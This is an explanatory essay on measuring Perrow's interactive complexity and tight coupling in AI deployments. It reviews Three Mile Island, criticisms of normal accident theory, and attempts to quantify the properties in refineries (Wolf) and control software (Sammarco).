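# Measuring interactive complexity and tight coupling in AI deployments

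## What did Perrow mean by interactive complexity and tight coupling?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to explain why some technologies have disasters that nobody foresees or manages to stop. He looked for the cause in how a system's parts connect, whereas most investigators had looked for a careless operator or a faulty component. The theory focuses on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned, or that people cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling is how little slack, delay or substitution there is to stop a disturbance in one part from reaching the next. Perrow held that a system high in both will eventually have an accident, and that extra warnings and safeguards can make matters worse because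 they add complexity.

AI models now run inside larger systems of tools, data, software, people and procedures, and some act as agents, taking a series of actions through tools with little human direction. Interactive complexity and tight coupling seem like a natural way to identify which of these systems are dangerous, but Perrow gave neither property a unit or a scale. Observers of AI deployments can record which parts depend on which, how fast agents act, how quickly an updated model spreads, and how many deployments rely on the same few models. Any of these might serve as a measure, but whether they do depends on exactly what Perrow meant by the two properties.

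Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that had been closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. A *Book Review* on Ohio University's site puts all four failures within the first thirteen seconds. Operators who did not know that the reactor was losing coolant cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable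 health effects.

### System accidents and component failures

Perrow later noted in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but not the combination. This was a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way no one anticipated. In a component failure accident, by contrast, a part breaks and the consequences follow a path that people already understood, even if they could do nothing about it.

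Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they belong to the system's design. He expected them to be rare, a point many readers miss. As he put it in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Component failures are far more common, even in nuclear and chemical plants. The size of a disaster does not determine whether it is a system accident. Perrow did not count the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the Bhopal gas leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each of them. A good measure of his two properties should therefore predict system accidents, but it need not predict accidents in general, or even the worst ones. There are few system accidents to test it on.

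Sorting accidents into the two types also takes judgment. A week after Three Mile Island, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures behind the damage, while Perrow counted four. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, left open which type a railway collision at Åsta belonged to. One error was enough to cause the crash, and several people had warned of such an accident, which suggests component failure. But the control centre had no effective way to reach the train crew once the train had left the station, which looks more like the mismatch between technology and organisation that concerned Perrow.

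### What belongs to each dimension

Perrow described each dimension by a list of contrasting attributes. The table gives both lists, in slightly plainer words than his.

| Dimension | Complex, or tight | Linear, or loose |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Interactions | Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one) | Dedicated connections |
| Interactions | Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
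| Interactions | Few substitutes | Easy substitution |
| Interactions | Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Interactions | Many controls that affect each other | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Interactions | Indirect information | Direct information |
| Interactions | Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |
| Coupling | No possibility of delay | Delay possible |
| Coupling | Fixed sequence of steps | Order can change |
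| Coupling | One way to reach the goal | Alternative methods |
| Coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack available |
| Coupling | Only the buffers and backups that designers put in | Buffers and backups that people can find on the spot |
| Coupling | Only planned substitutes | Improvised substitutes |

A chemical plant has a feedback loop, for example, when waste heat from one stage warms an earlier stage. According to SINTEF, this makes trouble hard to diagnose because automatic controls that keep the plant steady can also hide what is going wrong, and the effect of a corrective action may come back amplified or even reversed. Perrow's example of indirect information came from NORAD, the North American air defence command. Its equipment constantly sent the command posts a test message that reported zero missiles in the same format as a real warning. A 46-cent chip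 failed and changed the zero to a two. NORAD's staff had no monitor showing what the equipment actually sent, so they knew only what they had told it to send.

Proximity is the entry most likely to be missing from a diagram. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, which happened to gash it where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, leaked along a shaft into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. No one had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough together for one to affect the other.

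The list rests on a distinction between two kinds of interaction. For Perrow, an interaction is linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of production, or if it falls outside that sequence but is easy to foresee. For example, a crane operator who sees the cable give way above a boiler knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if it is unplanned, or planned but so rarely used that people have forgotten it, and the people involved cannot immediately see or understand it. This definition depends on both how the parts are arranged and what people know, so a measure of the arrangement alone covers only part of the concept. The same interaction between two valves could be complex for one crew and linear for a later crew that has read the accident report.

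Perrow also insisted that linear and complex systems differ in degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and complex interactions are few even in the most complex ones. Measuring complex interactions is awkward because there are so few of them and because, by definition, they include some that nobody has thought to write down.

Coupling is more straightforward, though the entries on buffers need some care. A tightly coupled system may have plenty of backups, but designers must have planned them in advance, because nobody will have the time or spare parts to improvise one. Improvisation is still sometimes possible. At Three Mile Island, operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed for cooling a core. One failed quickly, and the other ran for days. Companies sometimes choose tight coupling to save money. Just-in-time production, SINTEF's example, cuts the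 cost of holding stock but leaves a factory exposed when one supplier stops.

Perrow treated interactive complexity and tight coupling as independent, so that a system could have one without the other, but his lists for the two both include a shortage of substitutes. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a tightly coupled system as one in which each part has tight links to many others, so that a change in one quickly affects the rest. They conclude that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. If that is right, a count of links will reflect both properties at once.

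### The chart

Perrow placed about two dozen activities on a chart with his two dimensions as the axes. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, which puts it in the corner where he expected system accidents. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so people can understand a failure but cannot stop it from bringing down other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its members affect each other in unexpected ways, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line is loosely coupled and linear, since a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

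Perrow placed systems on the two axes by judgment. For example, he put mining on the loosely coupled side because miners can usually seal off an affected area, temporarily change the order of work and find substitutes. He then moved it some way back toward tight coupling because some processes in a mine cannot wait and the site itself removes some of the slack. He rated mining slightly more complex than linear because gas and pressure travel through shafts and tunnels in ways that nobody can fully predict. This reasoning is sensible, but it yields no number, and another reader of the same facts could place mining elsewhere. In a footnote that Leveson, Dulac and colleagues quote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Perrow conceded that a rough idea of how often system accidents happened may have guided his placements.

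A fixed dot on Perrow's chart also hides how a system's complexity and coupling change over time. SINTEF's report describes a blow-out at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, during an operation that its planners had not thought particularly complex. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply vessel might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but they had shut it down to avoid igniting the gas. SINTEF suggests that both properties change more than Perrow implied, though he did allow for some change. He remarked that the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* moved the ship towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of the chart when he decided to take a short cut through the Scilly Islands to catch a tide. A measurement of either property therefore needs a date, and probably a note of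 the conditions at the time.

### From a concept to a measure

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses the example of temperature, which it defines as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance. People can't observe that energy directly, so they use a thermometer reading as an indicator, an observable quantity that stands for an unobservable property. Perrow described a property and listed its signs, but he didn't supply a quantity to measure it by.

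Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the remaining work for people who evaluate generative AI. They start from the broad cluster of meanings a concept has in ordinary use. Evaluators must narrow these to an explicit definition, choose indicators and say how to combine their values before writing the procedure that produces the numbers. This separation lets people argue about the definition without having to infer it from the procedure.

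Suppose an analyst wants to measure common-mode connections, one of the fourteen entries in Perrow's lists, in a company's AI customer-service system. The analyst might define a common-mode connection as a part whose failure disables at least two others, and count those parts. The procedure must then specify what a part is. A model and the cloud service that hosts it could be one part or two, and analysts who decide differently will report different counts for the same system. The next step is to test whether systems with higher counts have more system accidents. The other thirteen entries would need the same work. Perrow gave no weights, so his lists don't determine whether two extra feedback loops matter more than one missing buffer.

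Reliability means getting the same answer twice. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate unreliability with a respected New York teacher whose score on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. It is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach set aside agreement between different raters as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is the obvious thing to check first for Perrow's chart, which he filled in by judgment.

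Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures the property it is meant to measure. A procedure can be repeatable without being valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, as a problem of validity. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of systematic error from American health care, where models chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Cost was easy to count and looked like a fair stand-in for need, but it also reflects how much access to care a patient has had. Black patients' care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Links between programs and seconds between actions are also easy to count, but they may not be valid measures of interactive complexity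 and tight coupling.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, some of which bear directly on Perrow. Content validity concerns whether an indicator covers the whole property; a count of connections, for example, leaves out "limited understanding". Discriminant validity concerns whether the indicator also measures some other property, as a count of substitutes might, since substitutes appear on both lists. Predictive validity concerns whether the measurements predict related things that weren't used to construct them. Agreement between two indicators is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may share the same flaw. Validity is a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that it has to be checked again in each new setting, so an indicator that worked in oil refineries would still need testing on AI agents.

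### Three levels

A measurement must also state which systems it covers, and for AI there are at least three ways to draw the boundary. The narrowest covers a single deployment, such as a tool that writes up consultations at one hospital, together with the records it uses and the staff who check its notes. A wider boundary includes every deployment that one organisation runs. At the hospital, this would add the billing and appointment tools, which may use the same patient database as the note-writing tool. The widest covers many organisations that share suppliers, such as several hundred hospitals whose tools run on one company's model.

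Whether a system is interactively complex or tightly coupled can depend on whether we look at one deployment or many. At one hospital the note-writing tool may be linear and loosely coupled, because a doctor reads each note and can type it herself if the tool fails. Across several hundred hospitals the model is a common-mode connection, and a fault in it reaches all of them. A map of any one deployment would show the supplier as a single arrow and leave out the other hospitals that use the same model.

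Perrow was less sure that his theory applied across many organisations. In *Accidents, Normal* he accepted, from a study of the dioxin contamination of a government building in Binghamton, New York, that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. But he also discussed the fear that a date fault in computers would set off failures around the world in 2000. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. He gave much of the credit to earlier repairs and to people watching for problems. Even so, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely connected to one another. Anyone who applies it to hundreds of organisations that share an AI supplier has to show that they could not work around a failure as the world did in 2000.

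## Why did critics say the two dimensions were not measurable?

Perrow's critics mostly argued that he had given no way to measure interactive complexity or tight coupling, not that measuring them was impossible. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999) objected to "ill-defined concepts" and "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes both phrases and treats these flaws as a problem to solve, since numbers would help people apply the theory in new areas.

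Hopkins thought the loose concepts left serious doubt about what the theory covers. Perrow had noticed something similar, remarking in the 1999 edition of his book that his idea that accidents arise from a system's complexity and coupling "has seeped into many areas where I never thought to apply it". There is no rule for deciding whether the theory applies to a hospital, a bank or a piece of software.

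Hopkins also complained that the theory explains very few accidents, seems wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy. He added that attempts to expand it with ideas about interest groups and power had in fact replaced it. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow praised one such expansion, Scott Sagan's study of the American nuclear defence system. Sagan added the limits of human reasoning and the competing interests of groups inside organisations to the causes of accidents. If group interests matter a great deal, two systems with the same connections and slack could have very different accident records, and no measure of Perrow's two dimensions would predict the difference.

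### Several properties under one name

In 2009 Leveson and colleagues, who approached the theory from safety engineering, made a more detailed case. They first argued that the definitions were vague. Perrow listed many features that make a system complex, but engineers distinguish several kinds of complexity, including interactive, structural and dynamic, and several kinds of coupling, including coupling through time, control, data and structure.

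These distinctions matter because different kinds of coupling need different protection, and a single score would not show which kind is present. Two programs that use the same customer file without having to wait for each other have data coupling but little time coupling. Extra time between their actions would give staff a chance to notice a wrong entry, but unless someone corrected it, a program that read the entry a week later would still get the wrong data.

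Leveson and colleagues also say that Perrow never defined coupling, which is a little unfair. The web essay *when accidents are normal* quotes him explaining that tight coupling is a mechanical term for "no slack or buffer or give between two items". But this definition covers only the extreme case. Almost every real system has some slack, and Perrow did not say how little slack makes coupling tight.

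Perrow's definition of an accident also complicates testing a measure. He defines an accident as a failure that damages more than one unit of a system and disrupts its output. Leveson and colleagues point out that by this definition, hundreds of people could die without an accident having happened, as long as the system was undamaged. They also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified. Nobody had anticipated the interaction, but Perrow's system accidents are interactions of failures, and no part had failed. Anyone who tests a measure against system accidents must first decide whether cases like this one count.

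### One rating for a whole industry

Perrow gave each industry one position on his chart, but Leveson and colleagues object that designs within an industry differ too much for this. For example, Perrow rated space missions complex and tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. They suspect that he generalised from American nuclear power, where the authorities had historically required one basic design. Engineers can choose how the parts of a nuclear plant depend on each other, even though nuclear reactions may be fast everywhere.

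Perrow knew that designs differ within an industry. In *Accidents, Normal* he noted that Canada's CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. The American reactors were scaled-up versions of a smaller navy design. He also wanted companies to redesign some dangerous systems to make them more linear and more loosely coupled, which would be pointless if an industry's position were fixed. But his chart has a single dot for all nuclear plants, which doesn't help anyone choose between two reactors, and a single dot for "AI agents" would be just as unhelpful to a company choosing between two agents.

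### Unlike hazards

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's chart deals only with likelihood and ignores the hazard, which is the event or condition people want to avoid. Comparing how likely two systems are to have an accident makes little sense if the accident would be an explosion in one and a lost form in the other.

Leveson and colleagues illustrate this with bakeries. Perrow considered the transformation of materials a characteristic of high-risk systems. Bakeries transform materials but are not high-risk, which he explained by saying that their interactions are linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery could have many nonlinear interactions and still be very unlikely to explode. Transforming materials is dangerous only when the process produces a lot of energy or something toxic and people don't control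 it adequately.

Perrow could answer that his chart ranks systems by how prone they are to system accidents, not by the size of the harm. He did say that universities are complex without having the potential for catastrophe. But he was not consistent. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that the catastrophic potential of complex, tightly coupled systems "is evident". His discussion of Bhopal in the same entry suggests that catastrophe depends on much besides these two dimensions. The US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. They did not become catastrophes because other conditions were missing. Perrow's list of these conditions includes the wind direction and an unwarned population nearby, which neither of his dimensions covers.

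### The accident record

Leveson and colleagues say that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling do not have more accidents than other systems, although they should if these properties cause accidents. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner of his chart, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. Manufacturing is in the safest corner, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

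Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Perrow's chart has a separate entry for chemical plants, and he named them among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so a high accident rate is roughly what he would have expected. He also said that mining accidents are typically preventable component failures, which his theory was not meant to predict.

Aircraft and nuclear weapons are harder for Perrow to explain. He can say that system accidents are rare even where they are inevitable, and that Sagan found many near misses with nuclear weapons. But Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's cases could mean either that the world was lucky or that the weapons were well defended.

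Perrow's defence also makes his theory harder to test. If total accident rates don't count against it, somebody has to use judgment to identify the system accidents and count them separately. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds that a clean record never rules out a later normal accident. No record could therefore disprove the claim that a system will *eventually* have one. It would be possible to disprove the claim that systems with higher scores have more system accidents per year of operation, but nobody can check that without a score.

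### Perrow's footnote

Perrow himself raised perhaps the most serious problem. He conceded in a footnote that accident frequency may have guided his placements. In his example, an analyst sees that air traffic control causes few accidents, concludes that it "must" not be highly complex and tightly coupled, and then looks for evidence of that. Perrow did not know how far this had affected his ratings, and he saw no way to rule it out because his scheme had grown out of the systems he had studied.

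The theory would be circular if analysts could identify complex and tightly coupled systems only by their accidents. Suppose an analyst takes twenty industries, labels the ten with the most system accidents "complex and tightly coupled", and then reports that complex and tightly coupled industries have more system accidents. That would be true whatever the industries were like, because the analyst used the accident counts to assign the labels. Perrow wanted to explain accidents by properties that a system has before they happen, so someone must be able to detect those properties without looking at the accidents.

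Hindsight can lead to the same circular reasoning even when the analyst has no accident statistics. Perrow's book begins with an ordinary morning that goes wrong because of connections between seemingly unrelated things, such as coffee and a loaned key. He comments that the system was suddenly more tightly coupled than anyone had realised. An investigator who studies a system after an accident will find such connections. A similar system that has had no accident may have just as many, but it will seem simpler because nobody has looked for them.

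Perrow made much the same complaint about accident investigators in *Accidents, Normal*. He wrote that they find conditions A and B at the scene and blame the accident on them, but that no one investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident. His complaint also applies to complexity and coupling.

The footnote partly conflicts with the charge that the chart fails to match accident records, because if Perrow had taken his ratings only from accident rates, the chart would fit those rates. The mismatch may arise partly because he was thinking of system accidents while his critics counted all accidents. He also had other reasons for many of his placements, as his discussion of mining shows. The footnote means that, even if the ratings have some value, the industries on the chart can't serve as independent evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how much their accident histories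 influenced where he put them.

### The case of air traffic control

Air traffic control shows how much the ratings depend on who makes them. Todd La Porte and others studied what they called high reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few accidents. Some of these researchers offered air traffic control as a counterexample to Perrow because they thought it was complex, tightly coupled and safe. Leveson and colleagues replied that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Perrow thought it had started out more complex and more tightly coupled, and that better organisation and technology had reduced both.

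Perrow gave evidence apart from the safety record when he said that separation rules and narrow routes had partly decoupled the air traffic system. Without that evidence, he could seem to have protected his theory by changing the rating of a supposedly dangerous system once it turned out to be safe, which is the problem his footnote warned about. Leveson and colleagues add that controllers work in separate sectors and hand aircraft over in limited, controlled ways. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and different kinds of aircraft have their own parts of the airspace. Anyone can check these features without knowing how many aircraft have crashed.

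Dulac and colleagues conclude that air traffic control seems to support Perrow's theory. They say the same of peacetime aircraft carriers, another favourite example of the high reliability researchers, because crews can delay or divert aircraft. If both systems are loosely coupled, his theory would lead us to expect them to be safe. This defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if someone had rated air traffic control from its rules before and after the changes, without knowing the accident figures.

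The rating also depends on where the rater draws the system's boundary. *Accidents, Normal* describes air traffic control as somewhat decoupled, but it also lists "the air transport system with weather information, traffic control and airfields" among complex and tightly coupled systems. Both statements can be true, since controllers may have slack within their own sectors while a storm closes several airports at once. But a critic and a defender who draw the boundary differently will reach different ratings.

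Perrow's later position on change is less clear. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder by his critics, says he asserted that complexity and coupling are independent of "time of operation". That is hard to reconcile with his account of the history of air traffic control, unless he meant that these properties change only when someone redesigns a system, not when it simply runs for longer.

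### What the critics thought possible

Leveson and colleagues thought that complexity and coupling could be measured. They called Perrow's identification of the two properties a substantial and important contribution, and they agreed that more complex systems are likely to have more accidents, other things being equal. They thought the circularity in his footnote could be solved by defining the properties more carefully and then observing them directly in each system's design, and they expected this to move many systems to a different place on the chart. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis also works from particular designs.

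Perrow would probably have agreed with much of this. In his footnote he asked for more rigorous concepts, tests on systems he had not included, and attempts to place the included systems differently. He later welcomed an attempt to measure both properties in chemical plants, and Sammarco has tried something similar for software. Perrow and Leveson's group disagreed mainly about whether accidents in some systems are inevitable. Perrow argued that safeguards add complexity. Leveson's group replied that he had considered only backups, and that engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling.

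The proposal to observe designs directly works better for tight coupling than for interactive complexity. An engineer can often tell from a design how long a process can wait or whether a substitute exists. But even a perfect record of the design would leave out unplanned interactions and what the operators understand.

Taken together, these criticisms give five requirements for any measure of either property, whether for AI deployments or for chemical plants:

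1. It needs a stated definition, precise enough for two people working separately to count the same things. The definition should say which kind of complexity or coupling it covers and where the system ends. An analyst who records how long staff have to stop a fault is measuring time coupling, and shouldn't present the result as coupling in general.

2. It needs a stated unit, such as seconds of delay or the number of parts that a failure can reach. With a rating of "high" or "low", nobody can tell whether a redesign made a system slightly safer or much safer. Expert ratings from one to five may be useful, but only if the experts know what a three looks like.

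3. The people who score a system must do so without using its accident history. They can work from designs, rules and operating records that predate any accident, and ideally they shouldn't know which systems have had one. They also need to examine systems without accidents just as thoroughly as those with them.

4. Comparisons must involve like hazards. An AI system that might quote the wrong opening hours and one that might delete patient records do not belong in the same ranking, even if their connections look identical. The amount of use matters too. Dulac and colleagues recommend calculating accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation, since a system that runs all day has more chances to fail than one that runs once a month.

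5. Someone must test the measure on cases that played no part in building it. The analyst should fix the definition, the unit and any weights before looking at how the new systems have fared. If the measure fails and the analyst adjusts it to fit, those systems have become part of building it, and the next test needs different ones.

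## Has anyone measured them, and did the measures predict accidents?

Researchers have tried to measure Perrow's two properties in oil refineries and control software, and others have used their judgment to rate AI systems. Frederick Wolf's refinery studies provide the best evidence because he compared his measurements with accidents. Refineries he scored as complex and tightly coupled had more accidents, but this may be because larger refineries have both higher scores and more leaks. Sammarco compared his software measurements with users' opinions, and the researchers who rated AI systems did not test their ratings against accident records.

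### Refineries and their accidents

Much of the early support for Perrow's theory came from examples and case studies, such as Sagan's work on nuclear weapons. Wolf wanted to test the theory statistically, so he scored refineries for interactive complexity in his doctoral dissertation, *Normal Accidents and Petroleum Refining* (2000). Refineries suit such a test because the United States has many of them, they do much the same work, and their owners must report accidental releases of hazardous substances above a set quantity.

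*A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) describes how Wolf divided a refinery into unit processes, links and nodes. A unit process is one stage of refining, such as distillation. Links are the pipes that carry raw material, by-products, finished products and waste. Nodes are the points where pipes and unit processes meet, and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf combined the numbers of unit processes, links and nodes with his knowledge of refining to produce an index, which, according to Sammarco, represented the largest number of states the refinery could be in.

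A state is one combination of conditions across the plant. A plant with only ten valves, each open or closed, would have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible states, and an eleventh valve would double that to 2,048. The number of states grows much faster than the number of parts, so even experienced operators of a large plant will have seen only a tiny fraction of its possible states. This fits Perrow's idea that complex systems can surprise the people who run them.

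But a plant can have many possible states without having many interactions. Ten valves on ten separate pipes have 1,024 combined states too, even if no valve can affect any other. An index based on possible states could therefore be high because a plant's parts interact in many ways, or just because it has a lot of equipment. Wolf's use of process knowledge may correct for some of this.

Sammarco reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. Wolf followed the dissertation with *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), whose abstract calls the study a "robust, parametric test" of the theory. A parametric test assumes the data follow a particular mathematical form. A statistical test can show that accidents rise with the index, but not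 why.

Plant size is the most obvious alternative explanation. A refinery that processes more oil will usually have more units, pipes and nodes, which raise its index, and more equipment that can leak. Suppose one refinery has 200 pumps and another has 400, and each pump has a 1% chance of a reportable leak each year. We would expect two leaks a year at the first refinery and four at the second. The index would correctly predict which refinery has more leaks, even though every leak was a simple component failure. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare refineries of similar capacity, or show that the index still predicts accidents after allowing for capacity.

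Another difficulty is that releases, fires and explosions include every kind of accident, while Perrow's theory is about system accidents. An index that predicts ordinary leaks could be very useful to a safety inspector, but it would not specifically support the theory. In a closer test, someone who didn't know the refinery's score would read the report on each release and decide whether it was a system accident.

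Wolf's index still meets more of the five requirements than Perrow's chart does. It has a unit, the number of possible states, and an analyst can count pipes and process units without looking at the accident record. The plants also have broadly similar hazards, since they all handle large amounts of flammable material. The definition is weaker, because two analysts with different knowledge of refining might disagree about which states are possible. The natural next step would be to keep the formula unchanged and test it on fresh cases, either later years or plants not used to develop it.

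The index can't be applied directly to AI because, as Sammarco points out, it is specific to refineries. Researchers could copy Wolf's general approach of choosing one industry, scoring many of its sites in the same way and comparing the scores with accident reports. For AI, this might mean scoring several hundred customer-service agents that can all issue refunds. The researchers would also need incident reports from all the companies that run these agents, including companies with no incidents to report.

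### Slack and money

Wolf also studied coupling. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he looked at 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and compared their resources with their accidental releases. He regarded resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling. This is plausible because a refinery that is short of money may keep fewer spare parts, less storage and a smaller crew, all of which reduce slack.

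He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and releases (p = .01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear in only about one sample in a hundred. That is fairly good evidence that the two are related, but the p-value does not give the size of the relationship. A well-funded refinery might have 5% fewer releases than a poor one or 80% fewer, and a company deciding how much to spend on slack would want to know which.

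Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, two refineries that use the same process can differ in coupling, which supports the critics who objected to giving each industry a single position on Perrow's chart. Companies that use AI make similar decisions. One might pay for a backup model and keep enough staff to do the work by hand, while another runs the same main model with neither.

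It is less clear that resources are a valid measure of coupling, because money affects safety in many ways. A refinery with a small budget may put off maintenance, train its staff badly or keep using old equipment, and any of these could cause more releases even if the plant had plenty of slack. Wolf's result would look the same whether the shortage of money caused releases through tighter coupling or through these other problems.

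A more direct measure might be how many hours one unit can keep running on stored material after the unit before it stops. Hours are a clear unit of measurement, and this measure is closer to what Perrow meant by slack. Researchers could check whether refineries with more hours of storage have fewer releases than others with similar budgets and equipment of a similar age.

### What users could predict

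Sammarco worked on mining safety at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Mines were replacing simple electrical controls with computers, and some machines had begun to move or start unexpectedly, which people in the industry called "ghosting". Sammarco counted 11 reported computer-related mining incidents in the United States and 71 in Australia between 1995 and 2001.

One of his examples shows why he was interested in what users expect. A worker switches a machine from automatic to manual to clear a jam, then switches it back, expecting it to continue from where he left it in manual mode. Instead, as designed, it resumes the automatic step it was on before the jam, and its rotating parts injure him.

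Software engineers already had measures of the complexity of a program's code. Sammarco thought these were inadequate because safety depends on the whole system, and because changes are difficult and expensive once the code exists. He worked from the requirements, which specify how a system should respond to each input. He wrote them in a formal notation, and a software tool turned them into a dependency graph, in which the points were variables such as "motion detected" and the arrows showed which variables depended on which.

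He then proposed 15 metrics to represent three of Perrow's attributes: interconnected parts, common-mode connections and multiple controls that interact. For interconnection he used cyclomatic complexity, which the computer scientist Thomas McCabe had devised for programs. It counts the independent paths through a graph, and for a connected graph the usual formula is:

*cyclomatic complexity = number of arrows − number of points + 2*

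Four variables in a row, joined by three arrows, have a cyclomatic complexity of 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With seven arrows joining the same variables, it is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5. He measured common-mode connections by counting the arrows leaving a variable, and controls by counting the arrows entering it or the changes that a single input caused. He got further metrics by applying such counts to different parts of the graph, from everything involved in a task down to one critical variable.

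These definitions are much more precise than Perrow's, but they are still ambiguous. Sammarco writes that the variable at the tail of an arrow depends on the one at its head, so the arrows leaving a variable show what it depends on. Yet he uses those arrows to count common-mode connections, where several parts depend on one. Either the description or the count seems to be backwards. Two analysts who resolved this differently would get different scores for the same system.

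Sammarco tested the metrics on a system that controlled the lights in an office. Sensors detected movement, daylight and whether the door was closed. The software kept the brightness steady as the sunlight changed and switched to another setting when the office had been empty for a while. People could override it with pushbuttons. The system was not very dangerous, but like many mining machines, it combined sensors, automatic control, manual override and responses to faults.

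Thirty-two volunteers from the institute used a computer simulation of the system. Each carried out three tasks with a simple version and a version that Sammarco had made more complex, which let him compare each person's ratings of the two. He used a crossover design, in which half the people tried the versions in the opposite order, to reduce the chance that practice would favour one of them.

After each task, the volunteers rated the system from 1 to 5 on questions about its predictability, observability (whether they could tell what it was doing) and usability. Three observers, who did not know the study's purpose, also took notes on what the volunteers said and did. Sammarco converted the notes into scores and gave them a weight of 30%.

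He excluded four people because they had given long strings of high marks that did not match the observers' notes. In one case, 34 of the 36 answers were fives and the other two were fours. This was reasonable, since some people tick the same box without thinking. But a person who gives both versions top marks may really find the complex one no harder, and removing such people tends to widen the gap between the versions.

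The table shows the median ratings from the remaining 28 people.

| Rating | Task | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 1 | 2.42 | 4.38 |
| Predictability | 2 | 2.50 | 4.67 |
| Predictability | 3 | 2.64 | 4.95 |
| Observability | 1 | 3.79 | 4.38 |
| Observability | 2 | 3.99 | 4.60 |
| Observability | 3 | 4.14 | 5.00 |
| Usability | 1 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Usability | 2 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
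| Usability | 3 | 4.04 | 4.25 |

Complexity affected predictability by far the most, lowering it by about two points in every task. The effect on usability was smaller, at only 0.21 points in the third task. People could apparently complete the tasks with a system whose behaviour they found hard to predict. This is a little worrying, because users who have no trouble with everyday tasks may not realise how poorly they understand the system until something goes wrong.

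### Which metrics mattered

Sammarco used canonical correlation analysis to investigate which of the 15 metrics was responsible for the difference between the two versions. This method weights the metrics and the three ratings so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. He then calculated how strongly each metric correlated with the metrics' weighted total (its structure correlation). Five metrics passed his cut-off of 0.25, and the ratings went down as these metrics went up.

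| Metric | Structure correlation | Confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent paths around a critical variable | 0.542 | 0.420 to 0.665 |
| Arrows leaving a variable | 0.316 | 0.175 to 0.463 |
| Changes caused by one input | 0.315 | 0.174 to 0.461 |
| Independent paths to the outputs used in a task | 0.294 | 0.148 to 0.438 |
| Arrows entering a variable | 0.272 | 0.127 to 0.421 |

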